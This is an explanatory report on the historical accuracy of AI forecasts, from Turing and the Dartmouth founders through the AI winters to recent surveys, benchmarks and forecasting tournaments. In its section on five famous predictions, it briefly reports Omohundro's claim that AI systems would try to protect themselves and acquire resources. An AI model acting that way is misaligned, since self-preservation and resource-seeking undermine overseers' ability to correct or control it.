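# Have AI forecasts been too optimistic or too pessimistic?

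## The two claims and the early forecasts, 1950 to 1990

People were forecasting the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) before the field had a name. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted when machines would be able to converse convincingly, and researchers, investors and journalists have offered dates of their own ever since. People now make two competing claims about how accurate these forecasts have been.

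Sceptics of near-term advanced AI say the field has overpromised for seventy years. They argue that its founders expected machines with the full range of human intellect within a couple of decades, and that later booms also ended in disappointment. They conclude that forecasts that such machines are close today deserve little weight. The opposing claim is that since about 2015, results have mostly come earlier than forecasters, including professional AI researchers, expected, so anyone who corrects for past error should expect progress sooner than the forecasts suggest.

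Both claims could be true, since they concern different decades and often different kinds of forecast. In this report, a forecast is *optimistic* if progress came later than predicted and *pessimistic* if it came sooner; neither word implies that the progress is good. Forecasts fall into three kinds, and a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another. A *timeline forecast* gives a date for human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. A *capability forecast* concerns what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as beating the world chess champion or reaching a certain score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). A *deployment forecast* concerns how widely people will use AI by a given date, or what AI will change.

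As long as human-level AI does not exist, the only error anyone can observe in a forecast of its arrival is a date that was too early. Suppose that in 1965 five researchers predicted human-level AI for 1985 and another five predicted it for 2060. In 2026, the first five forecasts have failed and the other five cannot be scored yet. Every forecast that can be scored was too optimistic, although half the group gave a much later date and may yet prove too pessimistic. This is a selection effect, because the forecasts that can be scored are not typical of the forecasts people made. It affects forecasts of specific capabilities much less, because a chess program can arrive before its predicted date as well as after it.

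A second distortion comes from which researchers published forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not indicate how soon their authors expected human-level AI. Researchers who doubted it would come soon may have had less reason to publish their views.

### Scoring Turing's forecast

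A forecast can be hard to score even when it gives numbers and its date has long passed. Turing (1950) described an "imitation game", now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. Turing's measure of storage capacity is equivalent to a count of bits, so 10⁹ is 125 megabytes. That is about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day, which had about 165,000 bits.

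No such machine existed by 2000. The closest thing to a proper trial was a set of experiments that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen first released in 2025. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part, and each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a human and a program side by side, then judged which was the human. The researchers gave some of the language models a "persona" prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a baseline.

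| System | Interrogators took it for the human | Interrogators chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |
| Turing's forecast for about 2000 | at least 30% | at most 70% |

Under the 1950 wording, the two stronger models met Turing's figure even without a persona. His forecast came true about 25 years late, so it was moderately optimistic. His storage estimate was further off. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour), so even at one bit each it needs about four hundred times the capacity he named.

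Meeting Turing's forecast is also different from passing his test. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70 per cent come from his prediction about the year 2000. His criterion for the test was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as they are when a man pretends to be a woman. In earlier games that Jones and Bergen ran, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human 49.7 per cent of the time, well above Turing's 30 per cent but below the 66 per cent that real humans achieved.

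Whether Turing counts as an optimist or a pessimist depends on which of his forecasts one picks. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts a BBC radio discussion of January 1952, two years after his first forecast, in which he put success in a test with "no questions barred" at least 100 years away, or 2052 at the earliest. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, and *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish in May 2026, with players free to ask whatever they wanted. If these count as unrestricted tests, the 1952 forecast was too pessimistic by a quarter of a century or more. A stricter judge would want longer sessions and expert interrogators before accepting that.

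### What the founders forecast

The first conspicuous miss was a forecast about machine translation. On January 7, 1954, an IBM 701 computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of scientists and government officials. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), included a capability forecast from Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". Dostert hedged by stressing that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out, and he compared the event to the Wright brothers' first short flight at Kitty Hawk.

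The system had 250 dictionary entries and six rules. Each entry carried numerical codes, which could make the program check a neighbouring word for a matching code and then either swap the word order or choose between two English equivalents. The program used these codes to translate the Russian *gyeneral mayor* as "major general". *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) shows that this design left little room for growth. The Russian sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and the linguists had written the codes for the most impressive sentences specially for the demonstration. When the Georgetown group won research money in 1956, it studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. The demonstration attracted funds, as intended, but it also gave sponsors the impression that good automatic translation was much closer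 than it was.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) were more careful in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave AI its name. They gave no date for human-level AI. They asked for ten men for two months in the summer of 1956, and thought this group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of a list of problems that included language, abstraction and self-improvement. They were wrong, however, about the main obstacle. They allowed that existing computers might be too small and slow for the higher functions of the brain, but held that the main difficulty was writing programs that made full use of them, at a time when the IBM 701 held only 73,728 bits.

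Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge the Dartmouth predictions "very wrong", which seems harsh given their modest wording. More usefully, they observe that a careful reader in 1955 would have had good reason to trust the proposal. Its proposers included the designer of the IBM 701 computer and Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory. They split the problem into sensible parts and knew that exhaustive search would not work.

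Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, was much bolder. He made four forecasts for the next decade in an after-dinner address to operations researchers in November 1957, which Simon and Newell (1958) published as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Two were that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would write music that critics took seriously. According to AGIRecord, an anonymous online tracker of failed AI forecasts, the best chess programs of 1968 were well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, forty years after the forecast. Simon also said that machines would match the range of the human mind in "a visible future", but he gave no date.

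In the sentence sceptics quote most, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, face-to-face service and some kinds of open-ended problem solving. But a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, provided the machine's lead is larger in other jobs. The context therefore doesn't weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be capable of by 1980, and that forecast failed. His nearby claim about which jobs people would still hold is a separate forecast, about deployment, and has proved far more accurate.

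Other founders did give dates for something like human-level AI. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". That forecast was wrong for any reasonable length of a generation.

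A far more extreme statement is often attributed to Minsky. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence and gives good reasons to distrust the article. Its author, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as ready to roam the moon for months when, by one historian's account, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that his view at the time had been closer to "four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for that line is from 1981. The quotation is too doubtful to count for either side, though the sceptics hardly need it because they can still cite the 1967 sentence.

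Famous individuals are a poor sample of a field. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. The first two groups, well over half the sample, were too early, since their deadlines passed in 1992 and 2022 without such computers. The largest group answered while the period of greatest hype was still running, but its forecast had not failed by 2022 and could still turn out too late. Someone who read only the quotations from Simon and Minsky would not know this group existed. The survey did not measure respondents' confidence.

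### The winters and what sceptics infer from them

Disappointed funders withdrew their support in stages. In 1966 a US advisory committee known as ALPAC reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the government cancelled its funding for such work. Hutchins thinks the committee was unfair to the Georgetown group in one respect, because it judged later systems against a 1954 showpiece whose sentences the linguists had chosen in advance. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. American military funding fell at about the same time. Historians call this period the first AI winter, but they disagree about its dates, and Nils Nilsson counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

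The boom was in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's decision rules to a narrow task. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The market then collapsed, as companies found the programs expensive to maintain and unable to handle cases their rules didn't cover, and a second AI winter began. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott and other senior researchers warned that expectations were too high.

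The sceptics' inference from past failures is stronger when it explains why researchers misjudge the work remaining than when it says only that forecasts failed before and will therefore fail again. In translation, in the problem-solving programs of the 1960s and again in expert systems, researchers had real successes on small problems. They judged how much work remained by how much they had done, but the remaining work involved difficulties they had not known to look for. *Fortune* magazine called this the "first-step fallacy" in 1982. Nobody has built human-level AI before, so forecasters get no feedback that would correct the habit. If this argument is right, an impressive system is weak evidence that human-level AI is near, and its builders' confidence adds little. The clearest example comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who note that the Dartmouth group should by any reasonable measure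 have been more reliable than Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, but that Dreyfus was the more reliable forecaster.

Muehlhauser's review weakens the case for this. He places the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, in part because the early failure had made them cautious. For 1971 to 1992, the forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all extrapolated from computer power. He reads the 1980s boom as being about commercially useful narrow programs. If he is right, the two winters followed different mistakes. The first followed failed forecasts of general machine intelligence, along with the failure in translation, and the second followed a failed forecast about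 the deployment of a product. For this period at least, "seventy years of failed predictions" would amount to one generation's error about timelines and a later error about a market.

Muehlhauser calls the evidence on the 1980s mixed and his study non-systematic. Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1981, a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers", does not sound like a narrow commercial venture. A sceptic can also fairly reply that exaggerated promises about products count as overpromising.

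Muehlhauser's review supports the sceptics on Dreyfus. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", Dreyfus argued that AI kept repeating a cycle of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He said that people rely on context and unconscious recognition in ways that the programs of the day did not capture, and that human language is too ambiguous for those programs. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the AI researchers who dismissed these arguments, but after reading the report he judged it "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and found that the field had mostly ignored or misrepresented it.

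But Dreyfus's success supports only a limited inference, because his argument was about one method. He often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something, but Muehlhauser takes him to have meant a computer running hand-written symbolic rules. The argument applies to a later method only if that method faces the same obstacles. Dreyfus's success also shows that someone could identify the obstacles at the time. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no computer specialist, listened to McCarthy and Minsky at a 1961 panel and was "not at all converted". At the same event, Shannon said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, one in which no single component had a simple, describable function. This is a fair description of later neural networks. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have been persuaded by Simon and Minsky with fewer than 15 hours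 of study, but would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce with more than 40. He admits that he cannot read Dreyfus without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

Shannon, too, was only partly a sceptic. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. But in the same article he observed that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially, so "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative".

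## Studies of predicted dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, an advanced-AI research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's.

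These dates came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. For a range he took the midpoint, and for a group of experts the median expert's date. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for partial AI, he used it unchanged. These choices can move a forecast a long way. Suppose one person expects AI "in about 100 years" and another "within 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out, the midpoint rule could put them fifty years apart. (AI Impacts is a research project on AI forecasting.)

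### Why experts might do badly

Armstrong and Sotala expected forecasts of human-level AI to be poor before they looked at any. Psychologists find that experts judge well when they repeat a task often, learn quickly whether they were right and can break the problem into parts. Human-level AI will arrive only once, if it does, and most forecasters learn nothing about their accuracy in the meantime. Almost the only condition in their favour is that everyone expects some error. Forecasters can do better by building a model and checking its interim predictions, but surprisingly many reported only a feeling.

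The paper also distinguishes "grind", meaning steady work with known methods, from insight. People forecast grind fairly well. Video games, for example, are often late but rarely absurdly late, even though making them takes a lot of creative work. Insight is much harder to forecast, because nobody knows how far away a missing idea is. Anyone who predicts AI from the growth of computing power is treating AI progress as grind, and so needs to show that no new ideas are required. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left this step out.

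Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They thought a forecaster could say little more than that such an old problem was probably not about to be solved. Events in 2026 supported their view that nobody can predict when such a problem will be solved. In May, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on it. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described it as no closer to a solution. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A day later, the communities around the proof-checking language Lean certified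 it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

But the proof also blurs the distinction between insight and grind. If AI systems can help find the missing idea, a developer may be able to gain some insight by using more computing power, which makes a forecast based on grind harder to dismiss.

### What the 95 predictions looked like

The predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years were common, and the standard deviation was 26 years even without the seven predictions that fell after 2100. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 that they classed as non-expert (39%). They concluded that experts added no value, and that there was some truth in the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The 15 predictions that had already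 failed clustered around similar time spans, so Armstrong and Sotala thought recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors.

That last inference is weak because only short-range forecasts could have failed by 2012, a selection effect that distorts the early record. In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts goes further and argues that the match is evidence against the inference. If people had always forecast in the same way, the failed predictions should have been shorter-range than the full set, which also includes long-range predictions whose dates had not yet passed. A close match would mean that recent forecasters gave fewer distant dates than earlier ones.

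AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI a similar number of years away, and chance could easily explain the differences. The exception was the six predictions made before 1980, which all put it less than 30 years away, the overall median. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

As the decades pass, people keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away. AI Impacts notes that a reasonable forecaster could do this too, even though it suggests a failure to respond to evidence. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year should give it a 50% chance of arriving within about 23 years. If ten years pass without it and nothing else changes that person's mind, the estimate should still be 23 years.

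A less charitable explanation is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. Nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

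Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law held, older people should also expect a shorter wait than younger people, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. The law may still fit predictions about uploading, which would save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

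### Grace's correction

The finding that experts forecast like non-experts was undermined by an apparent error in classifying the predictors. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken "expert authority" to mean that the predictor was an expert. That label appeared on 62 predictions and not on the other 33, which matches the sizes of the two groups in the paper.

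The "expert" label seems to have meant that a prediction rested on expert judgement without further argument, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers could count as an expert. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, was classed as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article with the disputed Minsky quotation, was classed as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others appeared in both groups, which would make the groups' predictions more similar. Grace saw only about ten obviously misplaced entries, so the label had some connection with expertise, but she thought it was too loose to conclude much about experts from the result.

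Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the predictors' fields and counted them again. The table separates researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, from other AI researchers.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
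| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with AI researchers outside AGI much less likely than AGI researchers and futurists to predict human-level AI in 10 to 25 years. But the samples are tiny. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" a single prediction. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but still saw a tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

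In his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala accepted the mistake but defended the paper's broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting timelines. He noted that expert predictions disagree widely, that many past ones were wrong, and that research on expertise gives little reason to expect skill at this task. The disagreement is good evidence, since predictions fifty years apart cannot all be close to the truth. The argument from research on expertise is also sound. The past failures count for less because of the same selection effect. None of this shows that experts are as bad as everyone else, which was the more striking claim.

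### Whose predictions were in the database

The sample is unrepresentative even with corrected labels. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and some entries that were not really about general AI, and added a few predictions the compilers had missed, leaving 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

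The search may explain part of this. The database's compilers were working for MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist circle. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that compilers with contacts in machine learning would have found a fairly different set of forecasts, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in this one, including the peak at around twenty years, which could reflect the habits of a few social circles.

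AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people to see whether people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a forecast. Overall, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. For example, the AI researchers Kruel surveyed gave a median date of 2062, versus 2051 in comparable public statements. But only about half the surveys gave later dates, and the AGI researchers Kruel surveyed gave dates two years earlier than comparable public statements did.

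Surveys don't remove every bias, because people who think AI is achievable soon are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* puts the resulting error at decades and says it is worse among AGI researchers. That seems too confident, because a selection effect can explain why enthusiasts give earlier dates but cannot show which group is right. Among predictions made after 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside AI and futurism. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, AGI researchers will have been the most accurate of these groups, despite having the strongest selection effect.

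### Forecasts built on computing power

In their 2014 follow-up, Armstrong and colleagues examined the reasoning behind five famous predictions instead of counting dates. Two were the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's critique. The third was the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980, in which a man follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle used it to argue that programs don't understand anything, but he set no limit on what they could do. Armstrong and colleagues still drew a testable prediction from his surrounding remarks, that programs built from neatly labelled symbols would fail, and they judged it correct. The fourth was Steve Omohundro's claim that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. They found it convincing as a warning of what could happen, but less so as a prediction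 of what would happen. The fifth was Ray Kurzweil's forecasting, which he based on trends in computing. They thought forecasts from explicit models generally deserved more trust than an expert's unaided judgement, and computing power is the most obvious basis for such a model.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind by estimating how much computation the human brain performs and extending the trend in computer power until it reached that level. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, lists a 1988 forecast by him for 2010. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he put the brain at about 10 trillion calculations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. By 2008 the fastest supercomputer could already perform a hundred times that many, but human-level AI did not follow. His hardware forecast was, if anything, too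 pessimistic, while his AI forecast was too optimistic because hardware alone was not enough. His defenders can fairly say that he identified something necessary, since later AI systems did need enormous amounts of computation.

Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. One already has in the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran, but the forecast is still open under a stricter standard. His predictions for 2009, from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, are easier to score. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements for nine volunteers to assess. The volunteers rated 27% of the statements true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive for such specific claims made ten years ahead. They were less impressed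 by Kurzweil's own assessment, in which he gave himself 102 out of 108.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for the same book's predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), he reported that these did considerably worse than the earlier predictions, with more than half strongly wrong. Many of Kurzweil's predictions concerned technology in everyday use, so they were forecasts of deployment as much as of capability. Extrapolating computer power correctly does not show whether people will want a product or how soon they will buy it. The scores also depend on how assessors treat predictions with several parts. An assessor who requires every part to be right will fail many predictions that another would call weakly true.

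In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced a much more elaborate model called "biological anchors". It forecasts *transformative AI* rather than human-level AI. She defined transformative AI in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

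The model begins with the amount of computation needed to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this figure, so Cotra took reference points from biology. A low one was the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest was all the computation that evolution performed in producing the brain. Estimates for artificial neural networks of roughly brain-like scale fell between them. These depended on how long the network had to work on a task before anyone could judge its performance, because longer tasks require more computation for each piece of feedback. Cotra gave each possibility a probability.

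She then forecast how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would become cheaper and how much developers would spend. Training becomes affordable in the first year *t* when

*S(t) × C(t) × A(t) ≥ R*

where *R* is the computation required with 2020 methods, *S(t)* is the largest training budget in dollars, *C(t)* is the computation a dollar buys and *A(t)* is the factor by which better algorithms have stretched each unit of computation. Since *R* is a range of possibilities and not a single number, the model gives a probability for each year. Cotra's median was about 2050.

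Yudkowsky objected that the biological comparisons are a poor guide to what engineers will need, much as a bird's muscles are a poor guide to an aeroplane's engine. If he is right, the model's precision is misleading, because its result depends on a range for *R* that has no firm basis. But the model shows where it uses each assumption, so people can check several of them separately, long before anyone can tell whether the final date is right.

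In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, which reduces *R*. She still saw reasons for delay, including possible regulation and the huge investments required. Because she also lowered the bar, not all of the ten-year shift is due to AI progressing faster than she had forecast.

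The model's inputs are a cleaner test. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computation. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, 30% compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% to a factor of 243, so this forecast was too pessimistic by a factor of about 65. She had warned in the original report that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

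## The case that recent forecasts have been too pessimistic

Many other forecasters have made errors like Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) argued that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months. He found the largest underestimates among the general public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. AI experts were more accurate but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

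Todd also scored his own forecasts, and they were too low on two benchmarks even though he had been more bullish than most on both. In 2025 he predicted that the best AI system would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The top score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

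Todd's questions are a convenience sample, since he had forecast most of them himself. For three of his five formal forecasts, the result fell within his stated range or looks likely to. The two clear misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low, but these benchmarks cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers can train AI on such tasks more easily than on most others, so these scores may exaggerate how far people underestimated AI in general.

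Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes that forecasters can correct. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also thought about scores in percentage points when he should have used ratios. If a system's score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, it has doubled, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

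### Early surprises

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued more generally that even the people building a technology often cannot tell that it is close. He gave the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should wait for experts to agree that human-level AI is near before preparing for it. The argument is a good reason to distrust experts who say human-level AI is far away, but it doesn't show that it is close. Poor foresight can also make experts too optimistic, as in the first-step fallacy.

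The best-known surprise of that period came in the game of Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take ten more years. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind had put far more people and hardware into the problem than earlier Go programmers had, so Coulom may have underestimated the coming investment as much as he overestimated the difficulty.

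In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 also surprised most experts, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

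Forecasters did better in Steinhardt's next contest, which covered scores in mid-2023. He also compared groups on calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. AI experts recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind gave similar central estimates but were overconfident, and Hypermind's superforecasters did worst.

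### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main question is when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the median answer moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

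The dates themselves depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which the technology would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Such differences in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, as much as the whole shift between the surveys. AI Impacts also asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet in 2023 the median answer for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. The date for occupations had also moved earlier, from 2164. Because both dates moved earlier, the direction of the shift is fairly trustworthy, but 2047 depends too much on the wording of the question to be taken as the profession's considered view.

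The researchers' forecasts of specific capabilities have a better record than the surprises above suggest. The 2016 survey asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed these forecasts after ChatGPT's release and concluded that the overall summary had to be "just right". But forecasts can look accurate on average when they are too pessimistic about language and too optimistic about robots. By the time of the review, AI had started writing high school essays but still could not fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds.

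The most recent survey wave was far too pessimistic about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than a thousand researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

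### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can avoid hand-picking surprises by fixing the questions in advance and scoring all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

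| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closely related, because someone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them. They are therefore better evidence of one large error than of four separate ones. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

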